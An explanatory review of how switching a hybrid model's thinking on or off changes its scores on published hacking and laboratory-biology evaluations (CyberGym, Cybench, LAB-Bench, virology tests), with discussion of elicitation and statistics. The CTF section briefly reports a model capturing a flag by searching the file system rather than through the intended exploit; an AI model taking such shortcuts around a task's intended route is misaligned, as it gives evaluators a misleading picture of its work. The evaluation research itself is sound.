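# Cyber and biology evaluations of the same AI model with thinking switched on and off

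## What does switching off a model's thinking change, and which published pairs do it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers call this working "thinking", "extended thinking" or "reasoning". Like every language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model that has already written down a plan, a calculation and a correction therefore has more text to base its answer on than one that answers immediately. A hybrid model can run with or without thinking, and the user chooses which.

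AI companies test new models for dangerous skills before release, and hacking and laboratory biology are two of the main areas. Scores in both have risen over the same years in which thinking became common. Hybrid models offer a fairly direct way to measure how much thinking contributed, because the same model can take the same test with thinking on and with it off. Few such comparisons have been published. People often cite others instead, such as DeepSeek's R1 against its V3 or OpenAI's o1 against GPT-4o, but the models in those pairs differ in much more than whether thinking is on.

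### How a model learns to think first

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the training. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from an enormous corpus. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and used a template to instruct it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for proper use of the tags, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

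This is reinforcement learning, and the particular algorithm (group relative policy optimization) scores each attempt against the others on the same question. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags and 4 are right. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model.

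Although the training did not specifically reward long reasoning, the model's responses grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps. The model also began to go back over its own steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition for American school students) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of readable thinking, another run of reinforcement learning, a round of fine-tuning on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and a last stage that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 differs from its base model by all of this training.

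Other companies publish less. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report for the company's first hybrid model, confirms that the model learned extended thinking through reinforcement learning but omits the details of that training.

### How the switch works

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which covers Alibaba's open-weight model family, is the best source on the switch itself. The team trained its flagship, Qwen3-235B, in four stages. The first two developed thinking in much the same way as DeepSeek did, with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems. In the third stage, the team taught the model to answer without thinking by fine-tuning it on a mixture of examples. In some, the user's message includes a flag that turns thinking on, and the reply opens with a full thinking block. In others, the flag turns thinking off,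 and the reply opens with an empty block and goes straight to the answer. The final stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task and rewarded the model for following the flags, among other things.

Switching thinking off inserts text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a developer sets `enable_thinking=False`, the chat template (the code that wraps a user's message in the markers the model expects) places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply. The model carries on from there, and in its training data an answer always followed an empty block.

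A thinking budget works in a similar way. Once the thinking reaches a set number of tokens, the software cuts it off, inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the model must answer now, and closes the thinking block. The Qwen Team did not train the model for this, but found that a model able to answer with full thinking and with none could also answer when its thinking was cut short.

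The system prompt sets Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maximum number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide shows how a developer can set the same limit in a request, using 10,000 tokens as its example. Newer Claude models mostly replace the fixed limit with adaptive thinking, where the model determines whether and how long to think on each request, and an effort setting makes it think more or less. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a similar effort parameter, with values from "none" to "xhigh" depending on the model.

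*HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for choosing between modes, defines one form of the setting as a number between zero and some maximum. Zero turns thinking off, while "on" can mean very different amounts of thinking. A model without such a setting can still skip its thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that fills the thinking block with one sentence saying that the thinking is finished. The model then writes its solution directly, and does surprisingly well. Thinking is off in such a run, but the developer never trained the model for that situation.

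### What stays when thinking is off

Switching off a model's thinking leaves its weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that was not trained to think. Qwen3-8B scored 82.9% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 59.9% for the older model. It scored 24.0% against 6.7% on AIME 2024, and 47.9% against 30.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models also had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that training to think caused the whole gap.

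The same group ran a tighter experiment. It took a single base model and fine-tuned three copies on 80,000 examples each: one copy on answers with thinking, one on answers without, and one on a mixture. On the 500 mathematics problems the mixed copy, with thinking off, scored 77.4%. The copy that had only ever seen plain answers scored 53.1%. (On AIME both were close to the floor, at 5% and 2.3%.)

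Part of the explanation is that the mixed copy kept reasoning with thinking off, but did so in the visible answer instead of the thinking block. Its thinking-off answers to those mathematics problems averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the plain copy, and were full of words like "wait" and "hmm". Alibaba's own Qwen3 models do this too. When the group had another language model judge the thinking-off outputs of three of them, it labelled 92% to 100% as containing implicit reasoning. The prompt may account for some of this, because the sample in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. The three models are also small, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the 235-billion-parameter flagship could behave differently, but the results show that switching thinking off does not always stop a model from reasoning.

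Agents can also reason between steps when thinking is switched off. In a hacking test, the model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and continue, often for dozens of turns. It can write notes to itself between commands, and each command's output gives it new information to work with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes a hacking benchmark run with the setting "no thinking", but the company also gave the model a "think" tool that let it reason between steps.

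Switching thinking off removes one place where a model can reason but leaves others open. If anything, the gap between a hybrid model's two runs understates what reasoning in the broad sense contributes. The gap between an older model and a newer one tends to overstate it, because that gap combines what training changed with what thinking adds when the model is run.

### Three kinds of pair

The cleanest comparison is a same-weights pair, meaning two runs of one trained model that differ only in the thinking setting. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B in both modes on a hacking benchmark, and Anthropic published a smaller comparison of thinking lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on biology questions. Gemini models whose thinking can be disabled also allow same-weights comparisons. *CyberGym* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking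 off but left it out of the comparison of modes, so that result has no thinking-on counterpart.

GPT-5 shows by far the largest gap in the CyberGym comparison, but it isn't a true on/off pair. The CyberGym team ran it at "minimal" and "high" reasoning effort and discussed the result together with the true on/off pairs. The "minimal" setting doesn't turn reasoning off entirely. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, the "none" setting arrived with GPT-5.1 and no earlier model supports it.

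DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a same-base pair, meaning two models that one company made by further training the same pretrained model in different ways. GPT-4o, a chat model, and o1, a dedicated reasoning model, are a same-developer pair. OpenAI has not disclosed how their weights are related.

| Pair | Kind | What it holds fixed | What it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on and off; Claude Sonnet 4, on and off | Same weights | Weights; in CyberGym also the scaffold and a limit of 100 steps | Thinking (a budget of 2,048 tokens, or none) and the cap on output (4,096 tokens or 2,048) |
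| Qwen3-235B, on and off | Same weights | As above | Thinking, and the same change in the output cap |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on and off | Same weights | Weights | Thinking; CyberGym has the thinking-off run only |
| GPT-5, high and minimal effort | Nearly a same-weights on/off pair | Model version, scaffold, limit of 100 steps | The amount of thinking, with no run fully off |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Same base | The pretrained base model | All later training, and thinking |
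| GPT-4o and o1 | Same developer | The company | Thinking, and possibly pretraining data, size and all later training |

Even the pairs in the top rows differ in more than whether thinking is on. Thinking uses output tokens, so the CyberGym team doubled the output cap for the Claude and Qwen thinking-on runs. In its own evaluations, the Qwen Team used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes, with a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). These differences are minor compared with the problem in the bottom row, where a reader cannot list what changed.

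### The tests

The two main forms of hacking test are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and vulnerability reproduction. In a CTF challenge, the tester hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to recover it. Anthropic's set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered websites, cryptography, vulnerable programs on remote servers, reverse engineering and small networks, and the company also used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four competitions. Scoring is simple, but a model can find the flag without the intended break-in, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet once did by searching the file system. Vulnerability reproduction uses real software. CyberGym has 1,507 of these tasks, drawn from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a short description of a known flaw and the source code from before the repair, typically several hundred thousand lines, and must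 build an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) argues that this rule does not establish which flaw caused the crash, so an input can pass by triggering a different one. A crash is also still some way from an attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) treats turning a flaw into a working attack as a separate skill and gives it a benchmark of 898 tasks, so "exploitation" overstates much of what the paired runs measure.

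Biology tests roughly divide into those that cover specialist knowledge and those that involve troubleshooting, where the model must work out why an experiment failed or how to fix it. LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark from the research organization FutureHouse, includes both. Anthropic used four parts of it: reading figures, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning work, and ProtocolQA, the closest of the four to troubleshooting, in which the model must spot the error in an altered laboratory protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, pairs virology questions with images. In its hardest version, the model gets the point only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Most of these tests consist of single questions with no commands to run and nothing to try out, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet no search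 or bioinformatics tools for LAB-Bench. With thinking off, the model can then reason only in its visible answer, which gives some grounds to expect that switching thinking off matters more here than when a model works as an agent on a hacking task.

Hacking evaluations usually report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and a large *k* can hide a real difference between thinking on and off. For example, if a model solves four challenges on 100%, 50%, 10% and 0% of its attempts, its expected pass@1 is the average, 40%. With 30 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the first two, has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ (about 96%) chance of solving the third, and never solves the fourth, so its expected pass@30 is about 74%. If thinking triples the success rate on the third challenge to 30%, pass@1 rises by five points, to 45%, but pass@30 rises by only one, to about 75%.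 Anthropic scored most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CTF challenges at pass@30, but reported pass@1 for CyberGym on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why thinking-off runs are rare

A dangerous-capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. If a model stays below the danger threshold with every advantage, the company can argue for lighter safeguards, but a low score from a weaker set-up doesn't support that argument. Companies therefore put effort into elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools, attempts and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different points in training, in both modes "where possible", and passed the highest scores to the people who decided on release. In the tests for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, it used extended thinking throughout, took the best of several answers and, when it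 could, tested a version without safety training so that refusals would not lower the score. Thinking-off runs evidently exist for at least some tests, but they had no bearing on the decision and most were not published.

Academic groups tend instead to test with thinking off, because thinking costs money. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full run of CyberGym costs about $3,000 in fees with thinking off. They kept it off in their main experiment wherever they could (OpenAI's o4-mini does not allow it) and compared the two modes on a random subset of 300 tasks. Results for both modes under the same conditions seldom appear together, because outsiders often settle for testing with thinking off while developers can afford to test with it on.

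The system cards of 2026 have more settings to report. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, Anthropic used adaptive thinking at maximum effort by default, and for many dangerous-capability tests it reported whichever version of the model scored highest. Two capability results came from runs without thinking: 65.2% on CyberGym, with the "think" tool described above, and 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The card gives no thinking-on score for either. Its labels can also be hard to follow, as a summary table marks the Terminal-Bench score "default thinking" while the chart marks it "no thinking".

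The highest effort setting is not always the best. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better at high effort than at maximum on two of the card's tests, one of abstract puzzles and one of diagnosing software failures. In June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had wrongly listed maximum effort instead of high effort as Fable 5's best setting on a simulated business task. A developer who wants a model's best performance now has to try different effort levels, and "thinking on" no longer refers to a single condition.

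Most top-end models no longer let developers switch thinking off. Anthropic's *Thinking* page lists the settings each current model accepts. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error if a request tries to disable thinking. Sonnet 5.5 lets a developer turn off the thinking before an answer but still writes short progress updates between tool calls. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, can run with thinking off, but only at high effort or below. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 still let developers switch thinking off completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", with no "none" setting, but OpenAI still offers "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and lighter model.

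Outside evaluators can therefore still test the same weights with thinking on and off in small or older models. For the strongest models, they can compare less thinking with more, as CyberGym did with GPT-5, but they can't get results with thinking off unless a developer runs the test internally and publishes them.

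## Do biology scores fall when the same model stops thinking?

Biology scores probably fall when the same model stops thinking, but only by a few points on the laboratory questions in the published comparisons. Few of these comparisons run the same weights on biology with more and less thinking, and even fewer switch thinking off. The clearest on/off comparison, for Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, shows a difference of 1.2 points. Larger models gain roughly 2 to 8 points when they go from a little thinking to a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with longer thinking on only one of four laboratory tasks, which involves finding a mistake in an experiment.

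### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four laboratory tasks

Anthropic used thinking throughout its biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the system card has no full set of thinking-off scores. Anthropic did run its four LAB-Bench tasks at several thinking lengths. In ProtocolQA, the model reads about the outcome of a published protocol with a changed or missing step and picks the correction that would fix it. FigQA covers figures shown without the text around them, SeqQA covers 15 kinds of question about DNA and protein sequences, and CloningScenarios covers cloning work, which here means joining a piece of DNA to a carrier so that cells will copy it.

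Only the ProtocolQA score rose with more thinking. Anthropic published this result as a chart with a one-line caption, and the text gives neither the scores nor the shortest thinking length tested. We therefore don't know how far the ProtocolQA score would fall with thinking off.

ProtocolQA is also small, with 82 questions in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With four tasks on the chart, one could rise by chance.

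The other three tasks probably stayed flat for some reason other than a ceiling on scores. Anthropic called the benchmark saturated only for the purpose of deciding on safeguards, where its threshold was human-level performance on all four tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored only 58.8% on FigQA with thinking at maximum effort.

### What the graders noticed

Anthropic's other evidence comes from 33 expert-written questions about biological weapons. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three groups of people: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the field, and specialists with doctorates. The model beat the specialists on 17 questions, below the threshold for concern of 27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which had no thinking mode, beat them on about as many.

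The graders said that thinking often did not seem to improve the answer. This is an impression, since Anthropic reports no thinking-off score for these questions and does not explain what the graders were comparing. The company also warns that hand grading makes the results vary.

The small number of questions also adds uncertainty. If we treat the 33 as a random sample of possible questions, the 95% margin on a score of 17 is five or six questions either way. Thinking could have helped the model answer three more questions correctly, a gain of nine percentage points, and we couldn't distinguish that gain from chance.

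### The same laboratory questions with newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tested models on ten science benchmarks, including a reduced version of LAB-Bench. They dropped FigQA because it needs images, and averaged ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios with equal weight. Only Qwen3-8B was run with thinking both on and off. For Claude Sonnet 4, they compared a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens to an unlimited one, and for OpenAI's models they compared low and high reasoning effort.

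| Model | Less thinking | More thinking | Score with less (%) | Score with more (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | On | 37.0 | 38.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 tokens | No limit | 53.4 | 57.2 | +3.8 |
| o3-mini | Low effort | High effort | 56.9 | 59.2 | +2.3 |
| o4-mini | Low effort | High effort | 59.7 | 63.7 | +4.0 |
| o3 | Low effort | High effort | 70.5 | 74.2 | +3.7 |
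| GPT-5 | Low effort | High effort | 66.6 | 74.4 | +7.8 |

All six models scored higher with more thinking. If thinking made no difference, each score would be as likely to fall as to rise, and all six would rise about once in 64 tries. This is fairly good evidence that thinking helps a little.

The individual differences are much less certain. With an 82-question version of ProtocolQA, the 11-point margin of error on that task alone would give the three-task average a margin of almost 4 points. Using the same questions in both runs removes some of this noise, but the mode effect for Qwen3-8B (its thinking-on score minus its thinking-off score) could easily be zero.

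The average also doesn't show which task's score changed. If ProtocolQA accounted for all of the change, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chart might suggest, its score would have risen three times as much as the average. That would be 3.6 points for Qwen3-8B, about 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 23 for GPT-5. A 23-point rise seems too much for one task, so GPT-5 probably improved on sequences or cloning as well.

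The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 may understate the gap between thinking on and thinking off, because the 1,024 tokens allowed on the "low" setting are enough to think through many multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 246 thinking tokens per question when Anthropic tested it on 100 English questions from a general-knowledge exam, though laboratory questions may need more.

Thinking helped Qwen3-8B far more on other subjects. Its score on undergraduate physics problems rose from 31.0% to 59.8%, and its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 47.0% to 53.6%. With thinking off, the model often reasons in its visible answer, which would narrow the gap between the two modes, but that should apply to physics as much as to biology. Some of the other results look odd, so relying on any single result would be unwise. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% on GPQA in both modes,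 and thinking lowered its score on Olympiad mathematics and physics from 28.5% to 21.3%.

GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, gaining more from high effort on LAB-Bench than on any of the other nine benchmarks. This may be because a model with 8 billion parameters has learned too little laboratory biology for thinking to help much, while GPT-5 has learned enough to reason with.

### Virology, pathogens and other biology tests

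The evidence on virology and pathogens is weaker still. It comes from an experiment in which Meta tried six system prompts on Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model built mainly for programming. The default prompt told the model to always reason in a thinking block before responding. Another condition had no system prompt.

| Test | Questions | Prompt asks for thinking (%) | No system prompt (%) |
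|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 101 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 100 | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 82 | 49.5 | 53.1 |

Code World Model did slightly better on all four tests without the instruction to think. Meta does not report whether the model stopped thinking without that instruction, and a model trained to reason may well reason without being told to, so this is not a confirmed comparison of thinking on and off. The differences are also small compared with the margins of error on Meta's final scores, which are about 6 to 8 points for the first three tests.

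The experiment is more useful for measuring how far scores move when only the prompt changes. ProtocolQA scores ranged from 48.6% to 53.1% across the six prompts. That 4.5-point spread is slightly larger than Claude Sonnet 4's gain from extra thinking on the three-task average. If a comparison of thinking modes also changed the prompt, the prompt change alone could produce a difference as large as the usual effect of thinking.

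Anthropic reports Claude Sonnet 4.6's FigQA scores only with thinking on and its scores on Anthropic's own life-science tests only with thinking off, so the two modes can't be compared on the same test. In the life-science tests, the model could write and run code. It scored 52.1% on carrying out bioinformatics workflows, against 19.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50.4% on drawing biological conclusions from unprocessed datasets, against 34.7%. A model can therefore beat its predecessor by a wide margin at biology without extended thinking, at least when it can run code and look at the results.

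### Recall or deduction?

Longer thinking helps Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ProtocolQA and not with the other tasks, probably because finding a planted error takes deduction. The model has to follow the procedure, work out what each step would do, and compare that with the outcome in the question. Writing this reasoning down should help. It is less likely to help with recalling a rare fact, since a model that never learned the fact usually can't work it out, or with reading a figure, since a model that misreads a label will then reason from the wrong number.

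FigQA fits this explanation well. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a simple tool for cropping images, its score rose from 58.8% to 77.1%, with thinking on both times. The model had evidently been missing details in the figures that cropping let it see. The graders' remark about the weapons questions also fits, if those questions mostly tested knowledge. Work outside biology gives some support too. Li and colleagues found that extra thinking helped more on science questions containing numbers, which usually call for calculation, than on questions without them. The reasoning model o1 also did better than GPT-4o at troubleshooting, though these are two different models.

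SeqQA and CloningScenarios don't fit this explanation well, because they also require deduction. Li and colleagues tried to keep only tasks that needed both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and they kept these two along with ProtocolQA. If only deduction mattered, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have improved on all three. Perhaps the model makes mistakes when copying and comparing long strings of letters, which would lower its score even if it planned well. This remains a guess, because Anthropic gave it no software for handling sequences.

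Thinking may help a model recall facts. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on worked mathematics problems, which taught it to reason at length but should have taught it no new science. They had both models answer science questions, extracted the general facts from each model's reasoning, and gave those facts to the original model as notes. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original scored 59.0% with notes from its own reasoning and 63.7% with notes from the copy's.

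In a separate quiz on the facts in the copy's notes, the original model scored 82.5% and the copy 81.5%, so the copy had not simply learned more. The original already knew most of what it needed, but the copy was better at bringing the relevant facts to mind. Thinking can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but it may well help with one that the model knows and doesn't immediately think of.

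A true on/off comparison from Anthropic points the same way. On a general-knowledge exam translated into 42 languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher with adaptive thinking at maximum effort than with thinking disabled. Some of the questions need calculation, and thinking may also help the model with languages it knows less well, so better recall may not explain the whole gain. Still, the exam relies heavily on knowledge, and the gain is larger than most of the effects on LAB-Bench.

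Troubleshooting depends on more than deduction. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 protocols they had used themselves, altering any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, describing an error and the failed result. Answering takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. In a trial with 12 specialists, the 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%.

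*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark from the laboratory-software company Benchling, found a similar divide. Models did better when they had to reason from experimental evidence to a conclusion than when they had to judge what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. Its developers suggest that this difference may explain why the models were weaker at troubleshooting.

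ProtocolQA, by contrast, uses well-known published procedures, so a model may have seen the correct version in training. With time to think, it could recall the original and spot the changed step without working out why the experiment failed. The one clear gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chart might then come from better recall.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about each question and gave them to two smaller models. On the three LAB-Bench tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 32.4% to 41.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 33.6% to 42.3%. Training the same two models on many worked reasoning examples helped much less, with the best versions reaching 33.8% and 36.6%. The smaller models also got some benefit from R1's reasoning, because R1 had picked out the relevant facts, but a shortage of usable facts seems to have held them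 back more than weak reasoning did.

Reasoning still helped when models were given the facts. With R1's facts supplied to both groups, the best reasoning-trained versions scored 43.9% and 48.7%, compared with 41.4% and 42.3% for the original models. Thinking therefore most plausibly helps when a model has most of the knowledge a question requires but must retrieve and combine it. That would explain why GPT-5 gained more than Qwen3-8B on laboratory questions, though the two comparisons used different settings and neither was designed to test this idea.

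A direct test would run one hybrid model on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench with thinking on and off. If thinking helps the model deduce the answer, it should raise scores on both benchmarks. If it helps the model remember published protocols, the gain should mostly disappear on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are unpublished. The test would need several attempts per question, and even then it could detect only a fairly large difference on TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions.

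Giving the model the relevant facts would be another way to separate recall from deduction. If the thinking-off run then caught up, recall would be the better explanation, whereas a remaining gap would favour deduction. A large on/off gap on a test of obscure biological facts would count strongly against the original explanation, as would a flat result on a much larger version of ProtocolQA. The comparison would also be worth repeating on LABBench2, a 2026 revision of LAB-Bench. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests from scientists, reports that LABBench2 uses free-response tasks in more realistic settings, so a model could not reach the right answer by ruling out the other options.

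## Do exploitation scores fall when the same model stops thinking?

When models think less, their scores on hacking tasks can stay the same or fall by up to about two-thirds. On CyberGym, three models that can switch thinking fully on or off scored 1.6 to 3 percentage points lower with it off, similar to the small losses on laboratory questions. GPT-5 scored 14.3 points lower, but its two runs compared high with minimal reasoning effort. On Cybench, two newer models solved almost exactly the same number of tasks in both modes.

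A hacking agent, unlike a model answering a laboratory question, can run a program and see what happens, so it may learn by testing what it would otherwise have to reason out.

### Four models on CyberGym

The flaws in CyberGym are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found them in open-source software written mostly in C and C++, and the projects have since fixed them. The agent gets the source code from before the fix, a working copy of that version of the program, and a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long. It submits each input file with a script, which runs the program and returns its output. If the program doesn't crash, the agent can change the file and try again.

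A run counts as a success if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues built both versions with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. Reproducing a bug is hard for people too, and the team cites an earlier study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

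The comparison between thinking on and off covers the random subset of 300 tasks. Each run could take up to 100 steps in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents.

| Model | Less thinking | More thinking | Score with less (%) | Score with more (%) | Difference (points) | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | On | 2.7 | 4.7 | +2.0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | On | 14.3 | 17.3 | +3.0 | 9 |
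| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | On | 17.7 | 19.3 | +1.6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal effort | High effort | 7.7 | 22.0 | +14.3 | 43 |

All four models did better with more thinking. In the three true on/off pairs, the gains were only five, six and nine tasks, so chance could explain any one of them. Qwen3-235B's 75% increase, for example, was a rise from 8 tasks to 14.

The team disabled tool use for the Claude comparison because these models did their extended thinking only in response to a user's message, not after receiving a tool's output. In an ordinary agent run, they would have thought at the start and then worked through dozens of steps without thinking again. The agents still had to run commands, so the models presumably wrote these as plain text and received the results as user messages, which would have let them think at every step.

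The Claude models had a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, within their 4,096-token output cap. If the budget applied to each response, as Anthropic's limit normally does, a Claude model could use about 200,000 thinking tokens over 100 steps, but only 2,048 at a time.

Scores on the full benchmark suggest how much results vary for reasons other than thinking. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on all 1,507 tasks and 14.3% on the 300. The 2.4-point difference is nearly as large as the model's gain from thinking, and it could come from the selection of tasks, disabling tool use or chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on both sets, 17.9% on the full one and 17.7% on the 300, so disabling tool use doesn't seem to have hurt it.

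Other changes to the set-up had larger effects than thinking had on the Claude models. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, scored 9.4% on the standard task. Its score rose to 13.1% when the team added a crash report showing where the code failed, and to 17.1% when the team also supplied the repair. GPT-4.1 solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks in each of four scaffolds, but it solved 18.4% across all four combined. Running a 2025 model in several scaffolds would probably have produced more successes than switching its thinking on.

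In biology, thinking may help partly by helping the model recall facts. Memory seems to matter less on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues compared scores on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older bugs and 12.5% on the newer ones, and GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 7.7% and 8.0%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it was tested on only 142 newer bugs. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only model in this comparison that was thinking, did no worse on the newer bugs. If thinking helps on CyberGym, it probably does so by helping the agent follow the code.

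### Why did GPT-5 gain so much more?

Much of GPT-5's gain from thinking comes from how badly it did at minimal effort, where it solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 did with thinking off. At that setting it scored 7.8% on the full benchmark, behind the older GPT-4.1. At high effort, it was only slightly ahead of the Claude models, leading Claude Sonnet 4 by 2.7 points, so it differed from them mainly in how much it lost without thinking.

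OpenAI's training of GPT-5 may explain this. Alibaba gave Qwen3-235B a separate stage of training in answering without thinking, and Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work in both modes. If GPT-5 learned most of its problem-solving in responses that began with long reasoning, it would lose more when that reasoning shrank to almost nothing. This is a guess, since we can't tell from scores alone how a model was trained, but GPT-5 also depends on reasoning in other tests. Wang and colleagues note that the jump matches OpenAI's own results on other benchmarks. GPT-5 also gained more from extra effort on the three laboratory tasks than any of the other five models did.

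GPT-5 may also have thought more. OpenAI's effort setting doesn't set a fixed token budget, and high effort may have allowed far more reasoning per step than the 2,048 tokens given to Claude. A larger budget might have raised Claude's scores further. This explanation can't be separated from the one about training using the published runs, because the two models differ in both respects.

A model can think before every action and still fail for reasons unrelated to finding bugs. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can't turn thinking off, solved only 2.5% of the full benchmark at medium effort. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run. They didn't see this behavior in the other models, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly at minimal effort.

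The team later used GPT-5 at high effort to search for previously unknown vulnerabilities, giving agents the source code of 431 projects but no bug descriptions. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7. The team didn't repeat the search at minimal effort, so it is unclear how much thinking contributed to those discoveries.

### No gain on Cybench's short tasks

In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (October 2026) ran two large models on Cybench with thinking on and off and found almost no effect. The models were Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, and alias3-max, an 800-billion-parameter security model made by Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics of Spain.

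The test used a version of Cybench that splits its 40 CTF challenges into 171 subtasks, each a question on the way to the flag. Each model had one attempt at each subtask, with at most five steps. After each subtask it saw the correct answer, so a mistake early in a challenge didn't prevent it from continuing. With thinking on, the models ran at maximum effort and could write up to 65,536 tokens, compared with about 32,000 with thinking off.

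| Model | Thinking | Subtasks solved (of 171) | Full challenges solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-max | On | 97 (56.7%) | 17 |
| alias3-max | Off | 96 (56.1%) | 13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | On | 93 (54.4%) | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Off | 93 (54.4%) | 14 |

With thinking on, alias3-max solved one more subtask and four more full challenges, so it must have solved a somewhat different set of subtasks, including more that completed a challenge. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that thinking made no significant difference, and since each model ran only once in each mode, the four extra challenges could well be luck. They could also be a sign that thinking helps a model finish a long problem even when it doesn't raise the number of steps solved.

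Alias Robotics had a stake in this result because its main comparison ranks models with thinking off and puts alias3-max first. A large gain from thinking would have undermined that ranking. The check for such a gain covered only the top two models.

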